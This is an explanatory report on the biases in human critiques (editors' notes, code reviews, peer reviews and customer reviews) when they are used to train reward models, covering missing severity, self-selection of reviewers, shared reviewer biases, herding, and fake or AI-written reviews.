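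A referee might write, "The authors tuned the method on the test data. Please rerun it with a separate validation set," and give the paper 3 out of 10. A reward model could infer from the comment that the reported results are unreliable, why they are, and how to check them. The low score suggests that the fault is serious, but it may also reflect the referee's dislike of the topic. Neither the comment nor the score shows whether the method would perform well in a fair test.

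### Customer reviews

A customer writes a review mainly to encourage or warn other buyers, and sometimes to get a response from the seller. The product is finished, so the customer has little reason to suggest a fix. The review usually describes a feature or the experience of using the product. It comes with a star rating for the whole purchase, but no revised version or editor's decision.

Take a two-star review of some headphones: "The battery lasts two hours, not the eight on the box. Fine for short trips." From this, a reward model could infer

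- that the seller's claim was false for this pair,
- that battery life matters to this buyer, and
- that the headphones still have some use.

From one customer's complaint about a fault in a pair of headphones, a reward model could not infer whether other pairs of the same headphones have the fault, whether a rival at the same price is better, or how the headphones sound. It would also learn little about writing, which is the language model's task. Reviews of books and recipes are closer to that task, though a buyer's star rating for a cookbook may reflect the photographs or late delivery.

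### The unstated standard

Suppose an editor reads two stories for the same anthology. On an experienced author's nearly finished story, the editor writes, "The ending is a cheat. She has to choose." On a beginner's rough draft, the editor writes, "A promising start. Try varying your sentences a little." Almost any reader would choose the experienced author's story, but the beginner's looks better from the notes because the editor judged each draft against what its author might do next, without stating that standard.

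In *Demanding peer review is associated with higher impact in published science*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) used a language model to split the review correspondence of 8,000 *Nature Communications* papers into separate comments and score the strength of each. Papers that drew stronger criticism received more citations over three years, even after the researchers adjusted for publication year, team size and number of referees.

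Citations measure attention as well as quality, and the sample contains only accepted papers. Papers that drew harsh reviews may have needed unusual merits to be accepted, so the pattern might disappear or reverse among all submissions. But a reward model trained on reviews from a journal that publishes them only for accepted papers would have the same skewed sample. If it learned to treat harsh words as a sign of low value, it would tend to rank the more cited papers below the less cited ones.

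Tone is also a poor guide in code review. Bosu and colleagues labelled a set of review comments, and a general-purpose sentiment tool classed 51% of them as "extremely negative". Of those, 57% were useful. Many of the comments classed this way were probably not angry, since even a plain bug report contains negative words.

Scores are useful when referees at one conference use the same scale. Star ratings are less useful because buyers may judge a product against its price. Someone might give £15 earphones five stars and a £300 pair four, but still choose the £300 pair if offered either for free.

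### Silence about what is already good

If two programmers solve the same problem, one solution may be fast and thoroughly tested while the other barely works. A reviewer might still leave three comments about variable names on the first and none on the second. Counting complaints would rank the second higher, but a colleague would choose the first. The reviewer didn't mention the first solution's speed or tests because they needed no work.

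Critics of all kinds write more about faults than strengths when they aim to improve the work. In the ICLR reviews that Kennard and colleagues labelled, 29% of sentences were negative about the paper and 11% were positive. Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues (*PRAIB*, 2026) counted an average of 5.6 weaknesses and 3.7 strengths per review in 804 conference reviews from 2025, some of which referees may have written with AI help. Praise made up 4.2% of the code review comments that Turzo and Bosu sorted.

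Filtering for useful comments would leave even less praise in the data. The Microsoft developers rated praise "not useful" because it didn't improve their code, but a reward model needs it to learn what the policy should keep. Without praise, the policy may learn to avoid complaints by producing safe, thin work.

Complete silence is even harder to interpret. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) cites studies in which 64.7% of pull requests (proposed changes to a shared program) received no comments and 18% received only a "looks good to me". The code may have been excellent or trivial, or nobody may have read it. Scores can also be uninformative. Kuznetsov and colleagues found a 2019 ICLR review with a score just above the acceptance line and the text "I will add it tomorrow", but the referee never did.

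Asking people directly whether a text needs changes doesn't produce a clear answer either. Rashkin and colleagues had annotators judge model feedback that called a story perfect as it stood. The annotators' agreement on whether the feedback was right was only 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

### Severity

A referee writes one sentence about a paper: "The test set includes examples from the training set." The referee writes four sentences about another paper: "There is a typo in equation 3. The labels in Figure 2 are too small. The introduction is too long. Please cite the 2019 survey." The second paper received four times as many criticisms, yet any expert would prefer it, because the first paper's results may be invalid.

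Counting faults works little better on real reviews. Żurawicki and colleagues found an average of 5.9 weaknesses in reviews of rejected papers and 5.2 in reviews of accepted ones, a difference of only about a sixth of the standard deviation across reviews. Jiang and colleagues found that referees commented most often on presentation in the first round, but criticised concepts, logic and novelty most strongly.

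*What Makes a Good AI Review?* (Jin, 2026) examined which objections decided whether a paper was accepted. Jin used language models to help extract 670 concerns from the official reviews of 48 papers on AI safety, half of them accepted. Each concern was graded as fatal, major, moderate or minor, and labeled by how the area chair treated it after the authors replied. Only 79 concerns, or 12%, were decisive reasons for rejection. The area chairs considered another 170 resolved, and they dismissed others or accepted them as limitations. A reward model that gave every concern equal weight would learn mostly from objections that didn't decide the outcome.

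A language model can use general knowledge to infer some of the missing severity, since its training text probably includes the rule that test data must stay out of training. But small differences in wording can mislead it. In one of Jin's examples, a referee noted that a metric "lacks formal validation of its estimator", a moderate concern that the authors resolved. An AI reviewer wrote that the estimator "does not approximate the theoretical quantity it claims to measure", which counted as fatal.

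Whether an author acts on a comment depends partly on how easy the fix is, so it is an unreliable measure of severity. *RbtAct* (2026) treats comments on experiments, evaluation, theory, novelty and reproducibility as major, and those on writing and presentation as minor. Authors responded with specific revisions to 71.6% of the minor comments and 50.7% of the major ones. Code review has the same problem, because renaming a variable changes the code just as visibly as fixing a crash. Turzo and Bosu criticise the earlier division of comments into useful and useless because it puts both kinds of fix in the same category.

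### Taste and fault

One customer gives a hot sauce a single star: "Far too hot for us. Threw it away." Another gives a different sauce four stars: "Pleasant, if a bit watery." The watery sauce has the higher rating, but most people who like hot sauce would choose the other one in a tasting. The first customer was saying that the sauce didn't suit their household, while the second was describing something closer to a fault.

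Referees mix the two as well. *ReviewMap* (2026) separates comments that assess what a paper does, including whether its claims have support, from comments on why the work matters, such as its novelty, importance and fit with the venue. Comments on why the work matters are only partly taste, since a referee can show that someone published the same result earlier. Whether a result is important enough for a particular conference is much harder to settle.

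In the *Nature Communications* correspondence, authors disputed comments about novelty and contribution more often than any other kind. This alone is weak evidence against those comments, because authors have an interest in defending their work. But strong criticism of novelty and of concepts was also associated with the largest citation advantages, so these objections were a poor guide to later influence, at least among accepted papers.

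Comparisons also reflect taste, but one person judges both items, so a dislike of spicy food affects the judgment of both sauces. Two separate reviews may differ because the reviewers have different tastes. Phrases such as "for us" or "too technical for a beginner" can help a reward model learn that an objection depends on the reader. When a critic presents a preference as a fault ("This sauce is inedible"), the model needs other reviews by the same person or of the same product to identify it as a preference.

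### The four kinds beside a preference comparison

The table compares what each kind of critique usually provides with what a preference comparison provides.

| Kind | Location of the fault | Reason | Remedy | Severity | Comparability across items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editor's note | Often a passage | Often | Often, with a revised draft | Seldom clear | Low: the standard varies with the draft |
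| Code review comment | Usually specific lines | Often, but some only ask questions | Often, with a new version | Seldom clear; a refusal to merge is a hint | Low: projects and changes differ |
| Peer review | Sometimes a section, figure or line | Usually | Often, as a request | Partly, from the score and meta-review | Moderate within one venue and year |
| Customer review | A feature or experience | Often | Rarely | Partly, from the stars for the whole purchase | Moderate for similar products at similar prices |
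| Preference comparison | None | None | None | None for single faults; the choice weighs them together | High for the two items compared |

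## Who writes criticism and who stays silent

People who write critiques differ from people who don't. The resulting selection bias is one threat to the second premise, that the people who write critiques are a suitable source, and it can distort a reward model even if every critique is sincere and accurate.

### Two decisions behind every critique

A critique reaches an archive only if someone chooses the item and then bothers to write about it. For any person and item,

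P(critique appears) = P(person chooses the item) × P(person writes, given the choice and how it went)

People who dislike horror rarely buy horror novels, so they seldom review them. People who bought one and found it passable may never post their opinion.

Differences in who chooses to write can be enough to reverse a ranking. Suppose 1,000 people buy product A and another 1,000 buy product B, which is slightly better. Satisfied buyers of either product write a review 2% of the time. Dissatisfied buyers write one 10% of the time for A and 20% for B, perhaps because B's failures are more infuriating.

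| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied buyers | 800 | 850 |
| Dissatisfied buyers | 200 | 150 |
| Positive reviews | 16 | 17 |
| Negative reviews | 20 | 30 |
| Negative share of reviews | 56% | 64% |

The better product looks worse, and ten times as many buyers would leave ten times as many reviews with the same percentages. Sterner (2026) argues more generally in *Biases in online reputation systems*, a survey of the evidence, that more reviews from the same self-selected group don't correct the selection bias.

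The ratio of negative to positive reviews equals the ratio of dissatisfied to satisfied buyers multiplied by the ratio of their writing rates. This is 0.25 × 5, or 1.25, for A and 0.18 × 10, or about 1.8, for B. If dissatisfied buyers of B wrote reviews 10% of the time, as those of A do, B would get 15 negative reviews and 17 positive ones, or 47% negative. Both products would still look far worse than they are, but they would be ranked correctly. An excess of complaints is therefore most harmful when its size varies from item to item.

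Selection distorts how often people report a fault, but not whether a particular complaint is true. All thirty complaints about B may describe a real defect, and one could be enough to teach a policy to avoid it. But the complaints don't show how common the defect is or whether B is worse than A.

### Who chooses the item

Readers who buy a book in its first weeks are often fans of the author. Li and Hitt (2007), in *Self Selection and Information Role of Online Product Reviews*, model this by giving each buyer two values, one for how much the buyer likes what they can see beforehand, such as the author's name, and one for how good they will find the book. If the two are positively correlated, the people most eager to buy are also the easiest to please, so early ratings are too high and later ones fall. If they are negatively correlated, as when the first buyers of some business software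 are unusually sensitive to its defects, ratings should rise.

Li and Hitt tested this on about 135,000 Amazon reviews of 2,203 hardbacks. Average ratings fell over time for 71% of the books, rose for 18% and showed no significant trend for the rest. Across the whole sample, the fitted average started at about 4.3 stars and settled at 3.9, with half of the drop in the first four or five weeks. Ratings were more likely to decline for books by authors with more previous hardbacks, as the explanation based on fans predicts.

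For 427 books, the average rating also dipped below its long-run level before recovering. Li and Hitt attribute this to readers who trusted the fans' reviews, bought the book and were disappointed. If so, an item's first critics also influence who criticizes it later.

But Li and Hitt had no ratings from buyers who never posted, so they couldn't distinguish a change in who bought from a change in who wrote reviews. In *Understanding and Overcoming Biases in Customer Reviews*, Askalidis and Malthouse (2016) found that ratings at four online retailers also fell over time among people who reviewed on their own initiative, but stayed stable among customers prompted by email. If early buyers had simply been easier to please, the prompted ratings should have fallen too, so at least part of the decline at these retailers probably came from the decision to write or from what reviewers saw on the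 page while writing.

Experienced critics also choose different things to review than beginners do. *The Good, the Bad and the Picky* (2025) compares experienced and novice users on two film-rating platforms. Experienced users watched better films on average, by external measures such as Academy Awards, and they rated more than 98% of films more strictly than novices did. Better films therefore got stricter raters, which narrowed the gap between their average ratings and those of weaker films. Correcting for this reversed the order in more than 8% of the comparisons between films.

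Selection at this stage can help. If a policy will write horror stories for people who ask for them, horror readers are better judges than a random sample of the public. Selection does harm when the people who chose the item differ from those the policy will serve, as when fans' reviews train a model that writes for newcomers.

### Who bothers to write

Ratings in online shops usually have a J-shaped distribution, with many five-star ratings, some one-star ratings and few in between. Hu, Pavlou and Zhang (2007), in *Why do Online Product Reviews have a J-shaped Distribution?*, examined over four million Amazon reviews. Four- and five-star ratings made up 78% of the total for books, 73% for DVDs and 72% for videos. A shorter account, *Overcoming the J-Shaped Distribution of Product Reviews*, appeared in 2009.

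The shape of the rating distribution could simply reflect what buyers think. To check, Hu and colleagues gave a music CD to 66 students and asked all of them to rate it. The 60 who did gave it an average of 3.12 stars, and about 10% of them gave one star or five. On Amazon, the same CD averaged 3.54 stars, and more than 60% of its ratings were one star or five. Students who felt more strongly about the CD also said they would be more willing to post a review.

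This experiment used one CD, and the students hadn't chosen it. People who buy an album may love it or feel badly let down, while students who receive one at random may not care much. The difference between the two groups therefore combines the effect of choosing the album with the effect of writing about it.

Karaman (2021), in *Online Review Solicitations Reduce Extremity Bias in Online Review Distributions*, could compare guests who posted reviews with those who didn't, because a hotel group supplied the private survey ratings of 389,789 guests from both groups. Among guests the hotel hadn't invited to post, 5% had privately rated their stay 4 out of 10 or lower, but these guests made up 10% of the reviewers. Karaman's fitted model implies that about 1.5% of guests who gave a 1 wrote a review, compared with 0.6% of those who gave a 10 and 0.2% of those who gave a 7.

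The hotel group also invited about a quarter of the survey takers, chosen at random, to post a review. The invitation raised the writing rate to about 37% for guests who gave a 7 and to about 60% for those who gave a 1 or a 10. Without it, the most dissatisfied guests were over six times as likely to write as those who gave a 7, and the invitation cut this to 1.6 times. Karaman measured the mismatch between reviewers and all surveyed guests with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which fell from 0.078 without invitations to 0.016 with them.

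However, only about 2% of the guests who received the survey answered it. Karaman's comparison group is therefore also self-selected, and the study can't show what the other 98% thought.

Unhappy guests were more likely to write reviews, yet most hotel and product reviews are positive. Both can be true because few guests were very unhappy to begin with. Their share of reviewers was double their share of all guests, but still only a tenth.

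### The direction depends on the community

On eBay, buyers with a mild complaint were the least likely to say anything. Dellarocas and Wood (2006), in *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, studied 51,062 auctions of rare coins in 2002. Of the buyers who left feedback, 99% were positive, but they estimated that only about 80% of all buyers were satisfied. In their simplest model, satisfied buyers left feedback 82% of the time, very dissatisfied ones 41% and mildly dissatisfied ones 2%.

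eBay's rules at the time help explain this. Buyers and sellers rated each other, so a buyer who complained risked a bad rating in return. In 2008 eBay stopped sellers from leaving negative feedback, but many disputes still left no trace in the ratings. According to Digitopoly's *Fixing the Reputation Score at ebay* (2014), 0.39% of 44 million US transactions in October 2011 drew negative feedback, while 1% led to a formal dispute. At least three in five disputes therefore produced no negative rating.

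Which hotel guests post reviews also depends on the site. In *The Platform Matters*, Han and Anderson (2025) followed guests who had answered a satisfaction survey and received an invitation to post a public review. On Google Travel, unhappy guests were less likely to post than happy ones, the opposite of what Karaman found among uninvited guests on the hotel group's own site. The difference between unhappy and happy guests was smaller on TripAdvisor.

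Prompting people to write can likewise raise or lower ratings. Askalidis and Malthouse found that customers prompted by email gave up to half a star more than those who wrote unprompted. But in an experiment Sterner describes, Airbnb offered guests coupons for reviewing properties that had no reviews yet, and the extra reviews were more negative than usual.

Reviews already on a site affect who posts new ones. *Frequent or infrequent*, from the Stockholm School of Economics, summarises research in which frequent reviewers were willing to contradict the majority, while occasional reviewers often stayed silent to avoid disapproval. Dissenting reviews on a site may therefore come mostly from a small group of regulars.

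In fiction, how positive comments are seems to depend heavily on the purpose of the community. *Cut the CARP* (Matiana, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a paper on scoring stories with a model trained on critiques, compares two collections of comments. The first is responses to stories on Reddit's WritingPrompts forum, where people post short fiction for others to enjoy. The second is more than 1.3 million critiques from a community where members comment on particular passages of one another's unpublished stories. An automatic classifier labelled 67% of the Reddit responses positive, compared with 32% of the critiques.

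In the critique community, negative comments were on average twice as long as positive ones, while on Reddit they were only slightly longer. If 68% of the critiques are negative and these are twice as long, they contain about 81% of the words. For a model trained to predict this text word by word, about four-fifths of the training would therefore be on negative critiques.

Using a deliberately low threshold, Matiana and colleagues flagged 38% of the negative comments on Reddit as potentially toxic, compared with 15% of those in the critique community.

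None of this shows that the Reddit stories were better. The two communities discussed different stories, and the purpose of one was to find fault. A reward model trained on both without labels for the source of each comment could learn to give higher scores to whatever is typical of Reddit fiction. The classifier may also have mislabelled some critiques, as the sentiment tool probably did with Microsoft's code reviews.

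### Paid annotators

Paid annotators have to judge every item they receive, including forgettable ones that nobody would review unprompted. To test their model, Matiana and colleagues recruited 200 paid participants through the website Prolific. Each read three short stories and matched them with ready-made critiques such as "This kind of drags on", even if the stories left them indifferent.

But these readers were a narrow group. Matiana and colleagues accepted only college-educated native English speakers who had signed up to Prolific and were willing to work for $16.50 an hour. Other projects use other rules, but anyone who commissions judgements has to decide who qualifies. The rewards in the driving study described earlier were learned from ten students.

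The people missing from a paid dataset are easier to identify than those missing from an archive. A recruiter who screens out non-native speakers knows who is excluded and can drop the rule, but nobody decided which readers would ignore a story on Reddit.

The simulations in the driving study suggested that requiring a judgement can also add noise. Matiana and colleagues encouraged each reader to select at least two of nine critiques, even if fewer than two seemed apt.

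### Weighting by the chance of writing

If a group rarely writes, each of its critiques can be given more weight. In the two-product example, satisfied buyers write 2% of the time, so each positive review represents 50 buyers. Each negative review of A represents 10 buyers, and each negative review of B represents 5. Multiplying the reviews by these weights gives 800 satisfied and 200 dissatisfied buyers for A, and 850 and 150 for B, which are the true figures.

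This correction works only if the analyst uses the right writing rate for each product. An analyst who applied dissatisfied buyers' average writing rate of about 15% to both products would estimate that 14% of A's buyers and 19% of B's were dissatisfied, and the ranking would still be wrong.

Weighting also assumes that silent people would have said much the same as the writers who represent them. It cannot correct for a group that never writes, because there are no critiques to weight. Where few people write, each critique gets a large weight. At the rates in Karaman's study, one unprompted review from a guest who gave a 7 would represent over 400 guests, so a single eccentric review could distort the result.

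*Reducing the Bias in Online Reviews Using Propensity Score Adjustment* (Han and Mikhailova, 2024) applies a form of weighting to the text of hotel reviews. It treats reviews prompted by a survey as more representative and uses their distribution to adjust the unprompted reviews, which tend to have more depth and insight. The method suits critiques because it keeps the richer text and takes only the proportions from the prompted reviews. But it assumes those proportions are right, and Karaman found that even invited reviewers over-represented the extremes.

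### Asking a random sample

A developer could instead pick buyers or readers at random and ask what they thought. This removes the need to estimate who would have written unprompted, but the answers are representative only if the people who reply resemble those who don't. With a response rate like the 2% in Karaman's study, choosing whom to ask at random doesn't make the replies a random sample.

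Low response rates also make it hard to collect enough replies. Distinguishing a product that satisfies 80% of buyers from one that satisfies 85% takes roughly 900 replies for each, by the usual statistical standards. At a 2% response rate, that requires sending 45,000 invitations per product.

Survey answers would be elicited critiques rather than naturally occurring ones. A small survey may be more useful for estimating how often people with different opinions write, which a developer can use to weight a much larger archive. Prompting may also affect the archive. Sterner cites a study of TripAdvisor in which email requests reduced the number of unprompted reviews, but Askalidis and Malthouse found that such requests changed neither the volume nor the character of unprompted reviews.

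### Modelling silence

The number of people who said nothing is also evidence, but it isn't enough by itself to show how many were satisfied. Product A has 16 positive reviews, 20 negative ones and 964 silent buyers. These figures fit 800 satisfied buyers who write reviews 2% of the time and 200 dissatisfied ones who write them 10% of the time. They fit equally well with 400 satisfied buyers who write 4% of the time and 600 dissatisfied ones who write about 3.3% of the time, and data from more buyers wouldn't settle which is true.

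Dellarocas and Wood could infer more about people who stayed silent because eBay recorded feedback from both sides of each sale. Buyers stayed silent 26% of the time when the seller left positive feedback and 70% of the time when the seller left negative feedback. If one side's bad experience makes the other's more likely, this suggests that people who stay silent are often dissatisfied.

Dellarocas and Wood's simplest model uses this clue to make estimates. Each trader can have a good, mediocre or bad experience and can leave positive, neutral or negative feedback or none, so each sale has sixteen possible patterns of feedback. The model explains these patterns with fifteen unknowns: the probabilities of the nine combinations of experiences, and three writing rates for each side. They found the values that made the observed counts most likely.

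They also proved that feedback from both sides isn't enough without further assumptions. They assumed that traders either report their experience honestly or say nothing, and, at first, that neither side's feedback affects the other's. The second assumption is doubtful on a site where people feared retaliation. In a later version of the model, they dropped it and used the timing of feedback instead, assuming that bad experiences take longer to report. The estimated share of satisfied buyers changed little, from 81.5% to 78.9%.

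The evidence from sellers is weaker than it looks because about 81% of their negative comments concerned buyers who never paid. A buyer who backed out of a sale may have stayed silent for reasons unrelated to the product.

Few archives of critiques record who stayed silent. A chatbot's developer can count the conversations in which nobody complained, but a forum seldom records who read a story and left without commenting. Even with that count, a model of silence needs separate evidence of how each silent person's experience went. A later crash might show that a code reviewer should have spoken up, but there is usually no such evidence for a novel that an editor returned without notes.

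Correcting for bias matters less when the bias is stable and the learner knows its form. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, modeled how buyers learn about eBay sellers from ratings that may be biased, and fitted the model to eBay's records and a survey. After 25 transactions, the chance of correctly identifying a seller's type was above 95%. Sellers accumulate ratings over many sales, but a short story or scientific paper may receive only a few critiques.

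## Systematic errors in critics' judgements

Even if every reader wrote a critique, the critiques could still be inaccurate. Collecting more critiques averages out an editor's random errors but not a habit such as complaining about grammar. Adding editors doesn't help if they all share the habit.

Suppose several editors score stories out of 10. Each editor's taste and mood move a score by about 2 points in either direction, and every editor also adds 1 point for formal prose, whatever the story's merit. If the editors work independently, the typical error in their average score for a formally written story is

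√(1² + 2²/n)

where n is the number of editors. The error is about 2.2 points with one editor, 1.4 with four and 1.1 with sixteen, and it never falls below 1.

A reward model learns patterns that hold across many stories, so it can average out random disagreement even if only one editor read each story. Such disagreement mostly means that the model needs more data. But the extra point for formal prose is also such a pattern. The reward model will learn it as part of quality, and training against that reward will make the policy's writing more formal.

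### Two committees, one set of papers

The organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, have twice sent about a tenth of their submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment in 2014 and revisit it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Of 166 papers, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101. The committees disagreed on the other 43, so each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

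*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger version of the experiment from 2021. The reviewers didn't know that a second committee was reading the same paper. The committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%. Committees that accepted papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on 35.1%. Again, each committee rejected about half of what the other accepted.

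The two committees agreed least about which papers were best. One chose 29 papers for talks or "spotlights" and the other chose 25, but only 3 were on both lists. A reward model trained on reviews like these may learn to distinguish weak papers from acceptable ones but get little consistent guidance on which of two good papers is better.

Afterwards, the organisers showed the other committee's reviews to the area chairs and senior area chairs of papers with split decisions, and received feedback on 99 of these papers. In 48% of the responses, the chair called the paper a borderline case with no real disagreement. In 45% the chair stood by the original decision, and in 7% the chair thought the other committee was right. Sometimes one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed.

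When two committees reach opposite verdicts on a paper, their written reviews are much more useful than the verdicts alone. The verdicts would be the same whether the committees disagreed about the paper's importance or one of them overlooked a broken proof. The reviews can show which happened, and a third reader can check the proof. Both sets of reviews are public for accepted papers in the 2021 experiment.

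### What extra critics can correct

Cortes and Lawrence split each score into three parts:

score = f + b + ε

f is the part of a paper's score that all reviewers share, b is a reviewer's general leniency or harshness, and ε is that reviewer's own opinion of the paper. Fitting this model to about 6,000 scores from 2014 gives variances of 1.28 for f, 0.24 for b and 1.27 for ε. Leniency accounts for about 9% of the variation, and the rest is split almost equally between shared judgement and individual opinion.

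A critic-specific term like b lets a learner adjust for a harsh reviewer, as long as that reviewer has scored several papers. Collecting several reviews of each paper reduces the effect of ε, because independent errors partly cancel out.

Neither remedy affects f, which the model defines only as what reviewers' scores have in common, though Cortes and Lawrence call it objective quality. If every reviewer favoured papers with long reference lists, f would include that preference along with real merit. Cortes and Lawrence similarly note that two committees that chose papers by counting references would be consistent without being correct.

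A more detailed model could estimate how much each critic likes long reference lists, but only relative to other critics, so it would miss a bias they all share equally. Detecting such a bias requires evidence from outside the critics' verdicts, such as an experiment that changes only a paper's reference list.

Averaging also removes disagreement, some of which is useful. Cortes and Lawrence point out that variation between committees can keep one type of paper from being rejected every time. A reward model fitted to the average opinion scores every output by that same opinion, so an unusual style that a third of critics love may never get the highest score.

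### Reactions to the author

In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) used such an experiment to test whether reviewers respond to authors' names. At WSDM 2017, a conference on web search and data mining, two of each paper's four reviewers could see who wrote it and two couldn't. They estimated the quality of each of the 500 papers from the scores of the reviewers who couldn't see names, then checked whether the other reviewers favoured certain authors among papers of similar estimated quality.

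The odds of a positive review, meaning the chance of a positive review divided by the chance of a negative one, were 1.63 times as high for papers with a famous author, 1.58 times as high for papers from a top university and 2.10 times as high for papers from a top company. If an otherwise similar paper had a 30% chance of a positive review, one from a top company would have a chance of about 47%. For papers with a female author, the odds were 0.78 times as high, but this difference was statistically significant only when Tomkins and colleagues combined their results with those of earlier studies.

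Two blind reviewers give only a rough estimate of quality, so part of the apparent favouritism may reflect real merit that they missed. The reviewers also chose which papers to bid for, and those who saw names bid more often for papers from top institutions. Tomkins and colleagues describe another experiment that avoids both problems by using a single invented paper. An orthopaedics journal sent it to reviewers under the names of two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons. Of the 119 who completed a review, those who could see the names were significantly more favourable.

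Code reviewers may respond to authors in a similar way. *The Pushback Effects of Race, Ethnicity, Gender, and Age in Code Review* (Murphy-Hill et al., 2022) analysed more than two million reviews at Google from the first half of 2019. It defines pushback as "the perception of unnecessary interpersonal conflict" while a reviewer is blocking a change. The study estimated pushback from the number of review rounds and the time the author and reviewer spent, which in earlier work had best predicted engineers' own reports of pushback. In that earlier work, a typical high-pushback review went through more than nine rounds.

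In an analysis that adjusted for the size of the change, the author's seniority and time at Google, and other factors, women had 1.21 times men's odds of pushback. Compared with white engineers, the odds were 1.54 times as high for Black engineers, 1.42 for Asian engineers and 1.15 for Hispanic or Latino engineers. Engineers aged 60 or over had more than three times the odds of those aged 18 to 24.

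Unlike the conference experiment, this study didn't randomise who saw the author's name. Murphy-Hill and colleagues caution that they could not control for some factors, including code quality. They had expected Asian engineers to get less pushback than white engineers, and suggest that writing in a second language may have prolonged some discussions.

Deleting names from an archive of reviews would not remove this kind of bias, because the verdicts already reflect it. A reward model trained without names could still learn to favour features common to papers from top companies, such as experiments that need enormous computing power. If reviewers are harder on people who write in a second language, the model could learn to penalise their phrasing even where the code is sound.

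The written comments did little to reveal either pattern. Tomkins and colleagues found the bias by comparing scores. Review length barely differed, averaging 2,073 characters when reviewers saw names and 2,061 when they didn't. Murphy-Hill and colleagues relied on the number of review rounds and minutes spent. Few reviewers would write that they rejected a paper because they hadn't heard of its author, but someone who knows which reviewers saw which names can detect identity bias from the verdicts alone.

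Hiding the author's name during review helps prevent reviewers from reacting to the person instead of the code. Google tried this with 300 developers, and Murphy-Hill (2022) reports in *Using research to make code review more equitable* that review times and quality appeared consistent with and without names. Anonymity also made the author harder to guess for some types of review. Critiques from anonymous review are therefore a safer source for a reward model, although reviewers who recognise a colleague's work can still be influenced by who wrote it.

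### Herding

Critics who see earlier opinions may follow them. In *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) tested this on a news site where users vote on one another's comments. According to MIT News, they randomly altered the ratings of 101,281 comments over five months. The next person to view a comment with an artificially raised rating was 32% more likely to rate it favourably, and the comment's final rating was 25% higher on average.

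An artificially lowered rating also attracted more negative votes, but other users' positive votes more than offset them. The herding appeared on stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on those about economics or IT.

The experiment studied votes rather than critiques, so it is most relevant to the datasets described earlier that infer preferences from upvotes. The Stanford dataset's timing rule stops early comments from winning only because they had more time to collect votes, but a later comment can still win because its first few voters happened to like it.

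Whether more ratings correct such distortions depends on who gives way to the crowd. In the model of Kontalexi, Gelastopoulos and Analytis (2025), in *Social Influence Distorts Ratings in Online Interfaces*, each person posts a mixture of their own opinion and the average they see:

posted rating = λ × displayed average + (1 − λ) × own opinion

λ ranges from 0 for someone who ignores the crowd to 1 for someone who copies it. If λ is unrelated to people's opinions, early distortions fade and the average settles at its true value. If the two are correlated, it settles elsewhere:

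long-run average = true average − Cov(λ, opinion) / (1 − average λ)

Cov is the covariance, which is negative when people with lower opinions are easier to influence.

For example, suppose half of a story's readers think it deserves 9 out of 10 and half think it deserves 5, for a true average of 7. The readers who liked it ignore the displayed average, while those who didn't move halfway towards it. The rating then settles at about 7.7, with the disappointed readers posting 6.3 instead of 5. Adding more readers of the same kind would not correct this error. The size of the error also differs between stories, so it can put a worse story above a better one.

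If people's susceptibility also depends on the average they see, the rating may have two possible long-run values, and the first few raters can determine which one it reaches.

Giving recent ratings more weight can help when the distortion is temporary. *Analytical and Empirical Study of Herding Effects in Recommendation Systems* (2024) estimates that this would make average ratings converge 41% faster on Amazon and 62% faster on TripAdvisor. This weighting would not help with the example above, where recent ratings are as distorted as older ones.

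The text of a review gives some evidence of whether the reviewer judged the product independently, which a star rating does not. Someone who writes that a laptop's hinge cracked in the second week, when no earlier review mentions the hinge, probably learned it first-hand, while someone who repeats an earlier reviewer's phrase may be adopting other people's opinions. But earlier reviews can also influence first-hand reports. A buyer who has read complaints about the hinge may inspect it more closely and truthfully report a small crack that they would otherwise have missed.

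### Fake and AI-written reviews

A paid fake review can include reasons as easily as an honest one. Someone who has never used the product can write that the battery lasted ten hours on a flight to Lisbon. A reward model trained to value specific detail might score this higher than a real buyer's "works fine". Purchase records and the timing of reviews may be more useful for catching fakes than the reasons given in the reviews.

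Kontalexi and colleagues show that a few early fake ratings do no lasting damage when a product's rating has only one possible long-run value. Only a steady supply of fakes would shift that value. A reward model trained on the review text is still affected by the early fakes, because they remain in the archive after the average rating has recovered.

A newer problem with peer-review archives is AI-generated reviews. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that an AI-text detector classed 15,899 of the reviews for ICLR 2026, or 21%, as fully AI-generated, and more than half as involving AI in some way. Pangram sells the detector, so it has an interest in the result, but in a test on reviews from 2022, the detector classed no human-written reviews as fully AI-generated.

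Shen and Wang (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, built a separate detector and found a similar rise. The detector flagged 0.1% of sampled ICLR reviews from 2022, none from 2023, 7% from 2024 and 20% from 2025. For the journal *Nature Communications*, the share rose from zero in 2022 to 12% in 2025. Shen and Wang trained the detector on AI reviews from one model and one prompt, so it may miss reviews written by other models, and it probably misses many that a person drafted and an AI polished.

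Banning AI doesn't stop reviewers from using it. At ICML 2026, another large machine-learning conference, organisers assigned reviewers, some of them at random, to a policy that banned language models or one that allowed them for understanding papers and polishing text. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) found in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* that Pangram's detector classed only 52.2% of reviews under the ban as human-written, compared with 37.0% under the permissive policy. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy reported a use that it didn't allow.

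The detector's figures don't show how many reviewers let a model judge the paper. A study that Kim and colleagues cite found that detectors often label human reviews as AI-written when a model has only polished the language. For this reason, ICLR uses detectors only to choose which reviews its area chairs should check by hand.

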